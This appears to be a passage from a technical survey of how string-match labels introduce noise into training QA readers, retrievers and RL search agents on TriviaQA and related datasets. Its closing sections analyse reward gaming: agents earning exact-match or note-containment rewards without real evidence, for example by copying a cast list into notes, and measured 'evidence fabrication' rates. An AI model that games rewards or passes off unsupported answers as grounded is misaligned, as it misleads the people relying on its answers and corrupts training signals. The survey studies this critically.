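All of these experiments keep the set of matches fixed, except Min and colleagues' loosened NarrativeQA test. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) expanded the set by accepting more names for each answer. They added every alias that Freebase listed for an answer, so that "Sun Life Stadium" also matched "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". For their main TriviaQA results, they used the Wikipedia aliases supplied with the dataset. They retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages per question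 and counted any passage containing an accepted name as evidence.

The aliases turned some passages that had counted as irrelevant into training examples, and brought back questions that had been dropped from training because no passage matched. Si and colleagues read 50 newly matched passages from each dataset to check whether the matches were sound. The EM scores below use only the original answers, so a model that predicts an alias is marked wrong.

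| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training questions, before and after** | 69,205 → 69,989 | 62,707 → 67,526 | 48,135 → 48,615 |
| **New matches judged correct, of 50** | 48 | 41 | 31 |
| **New matches judged wrong, of 50** | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| **EM, before and after** | 34.9 → 35.8 | 49.9 → 50.0 | 18.9 → 18.3 |

Training with aliases helped where the new matches were nearly all correct and hurt where a third of them were wrong. TriviaQA falls in between. Aliases added nearly 8% more training questions, but the score on the original answers hardly changed. When Si and colleagues also accepted aliases in scoring, the new training data raised the score by 1.2 points.

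The wrong matches in SQuAD come largely from the way people wrote its questions. Someone reading a paragraph may ask about a particular name in it. One question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, "the people's club". Freebase lists the nickname and the club's ordinary name as aliases, so every passage containing "Everton F. C." counted as evidence for the nickname. Another answer, "3", had the alias "III", which matched the name of a system for classifying plants.

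It is unclear whether these errors explain the whole fall on SQuAD. Only 480 questions were new, so if a third had bad matches, about 150 out of nearly 49,000 were affected. Aliases also added passages to questions that already had some, but Si and colleagues don't report how many. The difference of 0.6 points could also be partly chance, because the scores are averages of three runs and the spread between runs isn't given.

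Changing the scoring had a much larger effect than changing the training. Accepting aliases as correct answers raised the score of the unchanged TriviaQA reader from 49.9 to 54.7. Si and colleagues checked 50 of the answers that went from wrong to right and judged all 50 correct. The 4.8-point gain is larger than most of the gains from changing the training objective, so scores from studies with different alias lists are hard to compare.

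### How much noise, and which mention

Comparing answer strings also doesn't show whether a reader chose the right mention, which is what these experiments try to improve. In a TriviaQA example from Min and colleagues, the question asks for the state capital of Alabama, and the document names Montgomery several times. The hard EM reader chose the mention in the sentence that gives Montgomery as Alabama's capital, while the MML reader chose one that Min and colleagues consider unrelated to the question. Both readers returned "Montgomery", so both got full marks.

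Shao and colleagues checked by hand 50 DROP questions that three training methods answered correctly but through different calculations. Their own method used the right calculation in 58% of cases, the version of hard EM that skips uncertain examples in 30%, and plain hard EM in 10%. Differences in exact match or F1 may therefore understate how much a training objective improves the model's choice of evidence.

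None of these comparisons measures how much TriviaQA's wrong labels lower a reader's score. Every reader in a comparison trained on the same documents, including the quarter or so that may not support their answers, so the scores can be used to compare how well the objectives handle the noise, but not to tell what a reader would have scored with clean labels. Measuring the effect would require varying the amount of noise in TriviaQA itself, for example by adding documents that contain the answer string by chance, and retraining the reader at each level.

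*Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels* (2025) varies the noise rate from 0 to 50%, but in labels for training models that rank search results. On MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages, ordinary training gave a ranking score of 0.499 with no added noise and 0.451 at 50%, a fall of about a tenth. On LCQuAD, the same change lowered the score only from 0.897 to 0.892. The fall on MS MARCO was uneven, with a higher score at 20% noise (0.488) than at 10% (0.473). The same noise rate can lower scores far more on one dataset than on another, so these figures give little idea of how much worse a reader trained on TriviaQA performs because a quarter of the documents don't support the answer.

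## Experiments on filtering out unsupportive passages

If a passage doesn't support the answer, every mention of the answer in it is a wrong label, whichever one the training objective selects. Several teams have therefore tried removing such passages from training or giving them less weight. Exact match usually rose by between half a point and six points over an unfiltered baseline, though part of the larger gains comes from choosing better passages when answering, not from cleaner training data.

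### Hand-written rules

DrQA, the system that Chen and colleagues built to answer questions from Wikipedia, did not train on every paragraph that contained the answer. Three further rules applied:

1. The paragraph had to be between 25 and 1,500 characters long.
2. If the software detected named entities in the question, the paragraph had to mention them.
3. Each match got a score for the words and word pairs that the 20 words around it shared with the question. Up to five paragraphs with the highest scores stayed. If no match shared anything with the question, the question supplied no training data.

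The second rule would remove the sentence about the director of *The Guns of Navarone*, because it doesn't mention the Dodecanese Campaign. It wouldn't remove any passages for the question about the first periodic table with eight columns, because that question names nobody. The cast list of *Lab Rats: Elite Force* names the series but not Skyler, so the rule would keep it unless a paragraph has to mention every entity, and the paper is unclear on that.

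The rules were so strict that at most 36,301 (38%) of the 96,185 training questions in WikiMovies, a set of questions about films, produced an example. Compared with training only on SQuAD, further training on the surviving paragraphs still raised the reader's exact match from 24.5 to 34.3 on WikiMovies and from 11.8 to 19.5 on WebQuestions. But Chen and colleagues did not train a reader on the unfiltered matches, so these gains show that the paragraphs were useful but not whether the filtering helped.

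Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the word-overlap rule in *Contrastive Distant Supervision for Debiased and Denoised Machine Reading Comprehension*. With the passages supplied in each dataset, the rule raised exact match on Natural Questions from 48.7 to 50.4 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 78.4 to 70.6. One likely reason for the drop is that TriviaQA's questions share less wording with their evidence and more of them need several sentences, so a 20-word window misses much of the supporting text. The rule also leaves the reading model with fewer training examples.

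### Examining more paragraphs

In *Data Augmentation for BERT Fine-Tuning in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019) used the answer-matching rule to collect more data rather than tightening it. They searched Wikipedia with each question and kept every paragraph in the top *n* results that contained the answer. A larger *n* brings more examples but also more spurious matches. They chose *n* = 10, which gave about 1.4 matching paragraphs per SQuAD question and 3.0 per TriviaQA question.

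They also tried adding the retrieved paragraphs that lacked the answer, as examples in which the reader should find no answer. The table gives exact-match scores when the reader has to search Wikipedia.

| Training data | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| New matching paragraphs only | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| New paragraphs with and without a match | 48.7 | 54.4 |
| Original dataset first, then new paragraphs with and without a match | 50.2 | 53.7 |

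On TriviaQA, training on the new matching paragraphs alone gave worse results than training on the original data. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. A mismatch between training and test text probably isn't the cause, because the new paragraphs come from Wikipedia, like the test paragraphs, while much of the original data comes from the web. With three matches per question, a plausible cause is that some contain the answer without supporting it, but no one checked the paragraphs by hand.

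Training on paragraphs without an answer match as well as those with one raised the score by 6.2 points on TriviaQA and 4.7 on SQuAD, though it removed no spurious matches. At test time the reader scores 100 paragraphs per question, most of them irrelevant, and a reader trained only on matching paragraphs hasn't learned to give any paragraph a low score. The added labels are also noisy, because some paragraphs without a match do support the answer.

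*Distant Supervision for Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning in Retrieval-Based Question Answering* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much the same team, kept only the highest-ranked matching paragraph for each question. That cut the SQuAD matches from 118,406 to 64,244. The TriviaQA count stayed at 264,192, or three per question, so the rule apparently did not apply there. The best SQuAD score rose by a point, to 51.2, but the team had also changed how they chose the paragraphs without a match, so the gain can't be credited to the stricter rule.

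The reader picks one phrase from each paragraph and then chooses among those phrases. With the extra data, the share of SQuAD questions with a correct phrase among the picks hardly changed, but the share for which the reader finally chose a correct phrase rose considerably. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing paragraphs with each other more accurately.

### Learning which paragraphs to trust

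A hand-written rule keeps or drops a paragraph for good, whereas a trained model can give it a weight. In *Denoising Distantly Supervised Open-Domain Question Answering*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2018) put a selector in front of the reader. The selector gives each paragraph a probability, and the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = sum over paragraphs of P(paragraph) × P(answer, given that paragraph).

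One of their questions asks which country's capital is Dublin. Suppose two paragraphs contain "Ireland", where the first states that Dublin is the capital and the second only that it is the largest city. The reader gives "Ireland" a probability of 0.5 in each. With equal weights, each paragraph gets half of the training signal. If the selector weights them 0.8 and 0.2, the first gets 80%.

The baseline gave every paragraph equal weight in both training and answering. The comparison is therefore hard to interpret, because the selector also helps the system ignore irrelevant paragraphs when answering. *Ranking and Sampling in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to isolating the effect on training. It always uses a ranker to choose the paragraphs for answering, and varies only the training paragraphs. One version of the reader trains on randomly drawn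 paragraphs, while the other does the same and then continues training on paragraphs drawn with a probability that depends on the ranker's score. The table gives exact-match scores.

| | Quasar-T | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, equal weights | 38.5 | 55.6 | 42.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, selector | 42.2 | 58.8 | 48.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, random training paragraphs | 46.6 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
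| Xu and colleagues, ranker-weighted training paragraphs | 48.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 |

Using the selector in both training and answering added 3.2 to 6.1 points. Changing only the training paragraphs added 0.7 to 1.6, and some of that may come from the extra training. The two studies used different readers and test questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that well over half of the gain from a selector comes from using it at answering time.

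The selector also made the choice of training objective matter less. On the SearchQA development questions, a reader that credited only the most probable mention in each paragraph beat one that summed over all mentions by 3.3 points without the selector. With the selector, the difference was 0.4 points. However, a simpler selector, which processed each word without its context, lowered exact match on the Quasar-T development questions from 38.6 to 37.1.

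### An evidence extractor with more sources of labels

The selector and ranker learned from string matches alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, combined many weak signals instead. They worked mainly on multiple-choice reading tests, where the correct option seldom appears word for word in the text. They therefore initially labelled as evidence the sentences that shared the most words with the question and the correct option.

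About a dozen other signals could then override these labels. For example, an evidence sentence should contain a time expression if the question asks "when", and a person if it asks "who". Evidence sentences should also be neither very short nor very long. Neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label, and two evidence sentences for one question should be close together. The method treats each sentence's true label as unknown. It alternates between training GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to match the current label estimates and adjusting the weight of each signal to agree better with GPT.

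The first author's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Wang, 2020), compares this extractor with Lin and colleagues' selector. On Quasar-T, the extractor's top-ranked passage contained the answer string for 42.3% of questions, against 27.7% for the selector's. On SearchQA, the figures were 66.2% and 58.9%. The thesis gives no reader scores for either dataset, so the effect on answers is unknown. Unlike the selector, the extractor started from a pretrained language model, which could account for much of the difference.

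For the multiple-choice tests, the thesis does separate the two effects. It compares an extractor trained on the first labels alone with one that also used the other signals, with the same type of reader answering from the extracted sentences. The additional signals raised F1 from 70.2 to 70.5 on MultiRC, and accuracy from 56.3% to 57.7% on DREAM and from 58.0% to 58.9% on RACE. On MultiRC, an extractor trained on sentences that people had marked as evidence gave an F1 of 72.3.

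### Contrasting good and bad passages

Bian and colleagues kept all the matching passages but gave each one a confidence weight, so that passages with low weights count for less in training. The weight starts from the passage's search score relative to those of the question's other matching passages. At each update, the new weight is 80% of the old one plus 20% of a value based on the reader's current predictions.

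The method, called CDS, then adds two kinds of contrast. For each training passage, it finds others that contain the answer but that the reader gives a much lower probability, and trains the reader to keep the question's representation away from them. It also retrieves passages that resemble a doubtful match but lack the answer, and pulls the doubtful match towards them.

In one example, the question is about the capital of Nicaragua and the answer is Managua. A passage about Lake Managua began with a weight of 0.119, slightly above the 0.099 of a passage that names the capital. After training, the weight of the Lake Managua passage had fallen to 0.032, while that of the other passage had risen to 0.352.

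The table compares the strongest overall version of CDS with a reader of the same type trained on all matching passages.

| Exact match on development questions | All matching passages | CDS |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, supplied passages | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Natural Questions, top 20 search results | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| TriviaQA, supplied passages | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| TriviaQA, top 20 search results | 49.9 | 58.0 |

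The method gained 8 points on search results for TriviaQA questions but almost nothing on the passages TriviaQA supplies for the same questions. Most of the 20 search results don't support the answer, so the ability to compare passages can help a reader model much more there. Removing the contrast with low-probability matches reduced the gain by 4.2 points, and replacing the confidence weights with plain string-match labels reduced it by 5.9. These losses add up to more than 8 points, so the two parts depend on each other.

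Bian and colleagues conclude that CDS can outperform readers trained on human labels. It does so on the search results but not on the supplied Natural Questions passages, where a reader trained on human-labelled answers scored 63.0. CDS closed about a quarter of the gap between that reader and one trained on all matches. In a complete question-answering system for Natural Questions, replacing the reader with a combination of three CDS readers raised exact match only from 40.5 to 40.9.

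### Removing one passage at a time

To find evidence, Asai and colleagues tested which passages a trained reader needed to answer correctly. Their reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), generates an answer from 20 retrieved passages together. They split the passages into two groups of ten and ran the reader ten times on each group, leaving out a different passage each time. They labelled a passage as evidence if the reader failed only when it was missing, and as misleading if the reader succeeded only when it was missing.

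This test finds only some of the evidence. If two passages both support the answer, the reader still succeeds when either is missing, so neither is labelled as evidence. The same happens if the reader has memorized the answer. Asai and colleagues therefore used the test results only to train a second model, the labeller, and added paragraphs that people had marked in Natural Questions to its training data. The labeller is given the correct answer, and when it accepted a passage, the team agreed 95% of the time.

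The reader still received every passage, and it trained on two tasks at once, generating the answer and predicting each passage's label without the answer as input. Test exact match rose from 48.3 to 49.8 on Natural Questions and from 67.2 to 67.8 on TriviaQA.

To find out how much the quality of the labels mattered, they varied the source of the labels on the Natural Questions development set.

| Labels for the second task | Exact match |
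|---|---|
| No second task | 46.9 |
| String matching | 47.3 |
| Labeller trained only on paragraphs marked by people | 47.6 |
| Labeller also trained on the leave-one-out results | 47.9 |

Even string-match labels helped a little, and better labels added another 0.6 points, or about 50 of the 8,757 questions. This gain is small, given that string matching failed in 30% of the cases the team checked by hand.

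Asai and colleagues say that their method helps most on hard questions, which they define as those that the two readers could not both answer from the top passage alone. But on TriviaQA they report 36.0 for the new reader and 37.1 for FiD on the hard questions, and 94.8 for both on the easy ones. These figures are inconsistent with the new reader's better score on the development set as a whole. The two figures for hard questions may have been swapped.

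### Learning a filter from the labels it should correct

Most of these filters were trained on the same string matches they were supposed to correct. Lin and colleagues' loss includes a term meant to make the selector weight all paragraphs containing the answer string equally. The printed formula has a minus sign before this term, which would do the opposite and is probably a mistake. Xu and colleagues' ranker was trained to predict whether a paragraph contains the string.

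Such a filter can still be useful because it makes its prediction without being given the answer. It can't check for "Ireland", so it has to learn what paragraphs with an answer tend to look like, given the question. A paragraph that matched by accident will usually get a low score, but one whose match follows a pattern, such as a name in a cast list, will not.

The evaluations have the same weakness, because Lin and colleagues and Wang both scored their selectors by how often the top passages contained the answer string. If 30% of matches are spurious, a selector could have a perfect score and still put an unsupportive passage first for 30% of questions. Lin and colleagues recognised this and also compared the answers. On SearchQA, a selector trained separately on string matches and one trained together with the reader found the string almost equally often (59.2% and 58.9%), but exact match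 was 57.0 with the first and 58.8 with the second.

Filters give mixed results when checked against human judgement. On MultiRC, Wang's word-overlap labels had an F1 of 53.0 against the sentences that people had marked. The extractor trained on those labels reached 60.8, even though only the labelling rule used information about which option was correct. An extractor trained on the human marks reached 63.1, so the noisy labels were nearly as good for training. But on 500 questions from RACE's middle-school tests, the extractor scored 57.5, slightly worse than the 59.9 of its own training labels.

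The leave-one-out test doesn't use string matching to label passages, but it depends on a reader trained on answers without evidence. If that reader has learned to pick names from cast lists, it will fail when the list naming Paris Berelc is missing, and the test will label the list as evidence. The human-marked paragraphs should correct some of this, but they come only from Natural Questions, as do the passages in the 95% check, so the labeller's accuracy on TriviaQA is unknown.

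### Why the gains are modest

Many of the remaining errors have nothing to do with the training passages, so filtering cannot fix them. Asai and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from FiD on Natural Questions and attributed 23 to problems in the dataset, such as a missing answer alias or an ambiguous question.

Spurious matches also affect readers like FiD less. As with TriviaQA's pooled Wikipedia articles, FiD's 20 passages make a sound training example if any one of them supports the answer. A filter therefore helps mainly with questions for which none of the passages supports the answer, but those questions have no supporting passage for it to keep.

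Filters also discard passages that support the answer. The clearest case is the overlap rule, which lost almost 8 points on TriviaQA. Joshi and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of the documents in that dataset support the answer. When most labels are right, a filter has to be accurate to help more than it hurts.

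## Experiments on training retrievers and search agents

Like readers, many retrievers are trained on string matches. They learn to find passages that contain the answer (positives) and to avoid highly ranked passages that don't (negatives). A passage that contains the answer string without supporting the answer becomes a bad positive, and a highly ranked passage that supports the answer in different words becomes a bad negative.

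Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, introduced the best-known retriever of this kind, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). It uses two BERT models to turn each question *q* and each passage *p* into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The similarity s(q, p) is the dot product of the two vectors. DPR can match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage, which a search for shared words can't do. For a positive passage p⁺ and a set of negatives p⁻, training minimises

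loss = −log [ e^s(q, p⁺) / (e^s(q, p⁺) + sum of e^s(q, p⁻) over the negatives) ].

Suppose the positive passage for the Dodecanese question is the sentence about the film's director, and a negative passage credits the campaign with inspiring "the 1961 Navarone film". Each training step then moves the question's vector towards the useless sentence about the director and away from the passage that helps answer the question.

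Supporting passages that the labels miss can do more harm than their frequency suggests. Training pushes each negative away from the question in proportion to its share of the total in the formula, so it pushes hardest on the passages most similar to the question. A passage that supports the answer in different words is likely to be one of them. If it has 60% of the total and a random passage has 0.1%, the push on it is 600 times as strong.

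### How DPR chose its positives

Karpukhin and colleagues discarded TriviaQA's web documents, which they considered noisy, and searched Wikipedia instead. They split it into 21 million passages of 100 words and ranked these for each question with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query. They used the highest-ranked passage containing the answer as the positive example. They therefore had to assume only that this one passage supported the answer, whereas Joshi and colleagues assumed that every document containing the answer did.

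If none of the top 100 passages contained the answer, the researchers dropped the question. This cut the TriviaQA training set by 23%, from 78,785 questions to 60,413. The dropped questions are probably those whose wording differs most from their evidence, and a retriever like DPR should help most with those.

The negatives for a question were the passages paired with the other questions in its training batch, plus one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer string. Some of the BM25 negatives presumably supported the answer in other words, but adding them still raised the share of Natural Questions development questions with the answer string in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

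DPR was trained with positive passages that BM25 had retrieved and that were labelled only by whether they contained the answer string. It found the answer string in its top 20 passages for 79.4% of TriviaQA test questions, compared with 66.9% for BM25. A reader's exact match score on TriviaQA was 56.8 with DPR's passages and 52.4 with BM25's.

### Matched and human-marked positives

Natural Questions includes passages that people marked as evidence, so Karpukhin and colleagues could train DPR on either those passages or passages labelled as positive because they contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of development questions for which the answer string appears in the top retrieved passages.

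| Positives used in training | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 44.9 | 66.8 | 78.1 | 85.0 |
| Highest BM25 passage with the answer string | 43.9 | 65.3 | 77.1 | 84.4 |

String matching lowered the score by about a point. This is encouraging, but the score also counts spurious matches as correct. Both versions presumably trained on the same kind of BM25 negatives, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of supporting passages that string matching misses. The BM25 search here also used the question and the answer together, which favours passages about the answer. The result may not hold on TriviaQA, where nobody has marked the supporting passages.

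Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation*, compared DPR trained on human-marked passages with DPR trained on string matching, using the Natural Questions test set. The answer string was in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with human marks and 78.2% with string matching, but the exact-match scores for the final answers were 41.5 and 37.9. They attributed this to the amount of training data. The retriever with human marks could use only about three quarters of the questions, because the marked passages did not always match DPR's 100-word passages, while its reader could use all the questions. If they are right, the retrieval scores are close partly because the retriever with human marks had less training data.

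Distant supervision can work better than human labels. *WebQuestions* provides the title of a relevant page for each question, but *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) reports better results from using the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contains the answer. A likely reason is that a title identifies the right article but not the right passage in it.

### ColBERT-QA: letting the retriever choose its own examples

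DPR's positives can only be as good as BM25's ranking. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, use BM25 only to get started. Their retriever, ColBERT, keeps a separate vector for every word or word piece. It finds the best match in the passage for each part of the question and adds up the similarities. The system built on it, ColBERT-QA, trains in three rounds:

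1. Search Wikipedia for every training question, with BM25 in the first round and the latest ColBERT in later rounds.
2. Take the highest-ranked passages that contain the answer string as positives, for example the first three within the top 20.
3. Take passages without the string as negatives, from much further down the ranking as well as the top.
4. Train a new ColBERT on these examples, index Wikipedia with it, and start the next round.

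The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the top 20 passages contain the answer string, and a reader's exact-match score on development questions.

| | BM25 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, top 20 | 77.3 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | – | 69.5 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Natural Questions, top 20 | 64.0 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | – | 47.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
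| SQuAD, top 20 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| SQuAD, exact match | – | 49.4 | 51.0 | 51.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round, which used the same kind of labels as DPR. A ColBERT trained on MS MARCO's human labels found the answer string for 80.3% of TriviaQA questions, so training on noisy labels for the target questions worked better than training on clean labels for other questions. BM25's score on TriviaQA is ten points higher in these experiments than in the DPR experiments, presumably because the settings differ.

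Repeating the process can help because a better retriever finds evidence that shares few words with the question and negatives that are harder to tell from evidence. If it ranks more supporting passages near the top, a larger share of the passages there that contain the answer will support it. On TriviaQA the later rounds added only 0.9 points, perhaps because trivia questions contain enough distinctive names for BM25 to do well.

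In the third round, exact match fell by less than a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, although the string score rose. Khattab and colleagues suggest that a stronger retriever also returns more convincing wrong passages, which confuse the reader model. Some of the additional matches may also have been spurious. The drops are small enough that they may be due to chance.

Repeated rounds of training carry another risk, because the retriever's mistakes can become its next training data. If it ranks a cast list highly and the list happens to contain the answer, the list becomes a positive, and the next retriever ranks such lists higher still. Khattab and colleagues partly guard against this by splitting the training questions in half, so that a model never chooses passages for questions it trained on and can't return passages it memorised for them. But the split wouldn't stop a systematic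 error such as favouring cast lists, because they will turn up in both halves.

### DistDR: checking each match with a reader

Zhao and colleagues' system, DistDR, adds a test to the string match. It also handles questions that need two passages. One of their examples asks in which state the materials scientist Sang-Wook Cheong works. One passage places Cheong at Rutgers University and another places Rutgers in New Jersey. The second shares almost no words with the question, so the system searches for it with the question and the first passage together. Training repeats four steps:

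1. Search with the current retriever and keep the top results, which are chains of two passages if the question needs them.
2. Label a result positive if it contains the answer string and negative if it doesn't.
3. Run the current reader on each positive, and discard the positive if the reader's most likely answer is wrong.
4. Retrain the retriever and the reader on the highest-ranked positive that is left, which is hard EM applied to passages instead of mentions.

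Zhao and colleagues tested DistDR on Natural Questions and HotpotQA's two-passage questions, but not on TriviaQA. For HotpotQA, the table gives the percentage of development questions whose top ten chains contained the answer string, and the percentage for which one of those chains consisted of both human-marked passages.

| Retriever | Answer string found | Both marked passages found |
|---|---|---|
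| MDR, trained on human-marked passages | 85.2 | 75.3 |
| BeamDR, trained on human-marked passages | 84.9 | 73.6 |
| DistDR | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| DistDR without the reader's check | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| DistDR trained on chains from a word-matching search | 55.6 | 22.3 |

On this dataset, DistDR performs as well as the retrievers trained on human marks, and its exact match of 51.6 is close to BeamDR's 52.6. It compares less well with them on Natural Questions, where its exact match was 40.5. That was better than the 38.3 of the best other system trained on string matches, but below the 41.5 of DPR and the 46.0 of ANCE, a later retriever, both trained on human marks.

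Human labels may also have contributed to the HotpotQA result. Although DistDR used no HotpotQA evidence, its first retriever was trained on Natural Questions, and the paper doesn't make clear whether that training used the dataset's human-marked passages.

The reader's check added 0.8 points to the string score but 3.0 points to the score based on marked passages. So the string score, which most retrieval studies report, can fail to reflect most of the benefit of cleaner labels.

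After the last round, only 65% of the evidence DistDR chose for training matched the evidence marked by humans. Zhao and colleagues read 50 examples from the other 35%. In 38% of these, a single passage was enough to answer the question, in 28% DistDR had found other valid evidence, and in 34% the evidence was wrong. This suggests that about 12% of all the training evidence was wrong, or between 7% and 17% given the small sample.

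In one wrong case, the question asks which New York county has the sister school of Guwe Secondary School in Zimbabwe. The answer is Nassau County, but DistDR chose a passage about a different school there. The passage mentioned no other county, so the reader answered "Nassau County" and the passage passed the check. Retraining on it makes both models more likely to accept similar passages, and DistDR doesn't split the questions as ColBERT-QA does. Such errors did not become dominant in practice, since the share of evidence matching the human annotations rose with each of the early rounds and the retriever's scores levelled off after about five.

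### Relabelling with language models

Recent work on retrievers has concentrated on negatives that may answer the question. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a question, its positive passage and up to ten highly ranked negatives. The model copies out the part of each passage that helps answer the question, if there is one, then ranks these extracts by how well they answer it. *ARHN* relabels a negative as positive if its extract ranks above the positive passage's, removes it from the training set if its extract ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it has no extract.

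The training data came mostly from collections with human-marked positives, so the false negatives were passages that nobody had marked, not passages that lacked the answer string. They harm the retriever in the same way. For example, for a question about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance, one passage treated as a negative stated that Congress recognised it on June 22, 1942.

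Training on the cleaned data raised the E5 retriever's average ranking score across 16 test collections from 0.508 to 0.521. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Relabelling alone gave 0.511 and removal alone gave 0.510.

The result depends on the language model. A model with 32 billion parameters relabelled or removed an average of 3.8 of the ten negatives per question. A version with 8 billion parameters changed 7.0, and the retriever then scored 0.501, worse than with no cleaning. Even the larger model agreed only moderately with human judges on 500 question-passage pairs, with a kappa of 0.373, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

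ARHN corrects labels that miss a passage's support for the answer, but it keeps spurious matches because it never drops the original positive. Choi and colleagues argue that the new positives can make up for a poor original. That should work if the model finds nothing useful in the original positive, since every passage with an extract then ranks above it. But their instructions also require an extract to rank below the original positive's if the two give different answers. If a spurious match yields a misleading extract, ARHN may therefore remove the passages that support the right answer.

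Chang (2025), in *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages*, kept DPR's way of choosing passages but trained on up to three positives per question. The share of questions with the answer string in the top 20 passages rose only from 79.4% to 79.9% on TriviaQA. It rose from 78.4% to 80.4% on Natural Questions and fell from 63.2% to 52.7% on SQuAD. Chang suspects that too few SQuAD questions had three positives. Spurious matches may also be a cause, since many of the extra matches from aliases on SQuAD were wrong.

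Using more positives does not correct either kind of error. If a question's first match is spurious, the extra positives may include a sound one, but they also add spurious matches to questions that had none. DPR's hard negatives already excluded passages containing the answer string, so most of the extra positives had previously gone unused.

*Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels*, by contrast, could reduce the harm from both errors. Its method replaces each passage's single label with a set of plausible labels, based on the original label and the model's confidence. But its tests used artificial noise, so it is unclear how well the method handles the systematic errors of string matching.

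### Rewarding an agent for a matching answer

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search and what to search for. Recent agents learn this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is based on string matching.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for training search agents. Its model reasons in writing and can issue a search query at any point, and the system then inserts the top three Wikipedia passages into the model's text. The model continues until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise, and *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes this reward as representative of earlier search agents.

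Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and used TriviaQA only for testing. They excluded retrieved text from the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce a spurious passage, although such a passage can still affect what it writes next.

The reward depends only on the answer, so an agent can earn it without evidence. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way but without a search engine. It correctly answered 53.9% of TriviaQA questions (63.8% with search), 29.7% of Natural Questions (48.0% with search) and 24.2% of HotpotQA (43.3% with search). A model that ignored its search results could therefore have earned perhaps a quarter of the rewards in training.

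However, an agent that guesses from a spurious passage earns less reward on average. If it picks one of five actresses from a cast list, it will be right about one time in five, but with a passage that names the role it will be right nearly every time. The reward therefore favours real evidence where the agent can find it, unless the model already knows the answer and can be right with any passage.

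*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still treats Search-R1 as the reference recipe, though many newer systems also reward individual steps. Others changed how the answer is compared with the correct one. *R1-Searcher* (2025) tested rewards based on exact match, on a looser match that presumably accepts any output containing the answer, and on F1. F1 gave the best results, up to 52.6% better on average than exact match, but this comes from a single run with one model size.

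### Rewarding notes that contain the answer

*Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule closer to TriviaQA's. Its agent, AutoRefine, writes short notes after each search, keeping what seems useful. The main reward is the F1 of the final answer. If that is 0 but the notes contain every word of the recorded answer, the agent gets a reward of 0.1.

As the formula defines it, this test is looser than TriviaQA's because the words can be anywhere in the notes, so "George" in one sentence and "Washington" in another would count. The agent also writes the notes itself, so the words don't have to come from a retrieved passage. An agent could copy a whole cast list into its notes and get the 0.1 without working out who plays the role.

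The training method can increase the effect of this small reward. AutoRefine compares several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all five attempts give wrong answers, but one has the answer in its notes. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the attempt with the notes scores 2.0. It would score the same if its reward had been 1. So on questions that the agent always gets wrong, a string match in the notes gets as much weight as a correct answer would.

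The extra reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's exact match from 37.6% to 40.5%, averaged over seven test sets, and from 58.3% to 62.0% on TriviaQA. The agent's notes were about a quarter as long as the retrieved text, so it wasn't simply copying everything. Shi and colleagues also report that its searches and notes contained the answer more often with the reward, but they measured this with the same string test that the reward uses.

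### Agents that answer without support

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often trained agents reason without support from what they retrieved, which the paper calls evidence fabrication. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the retrieved text. The fabrication rate was 16.0% for Search-R1, 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1% for AutoRefine.

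Huang and colleagues blame the reward, which is the same whether an answer comes from evidence or memory. Their rates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers compared trained agents with one another, not with the same model before training. AutoRefine, the agent with an extra reward for string matches, also had the lowest of the three rates, but its note-taking step may be the reason. The judge ignored whether the final answer was correct, so some of the 16.0% may be correct answers that the model remembered.

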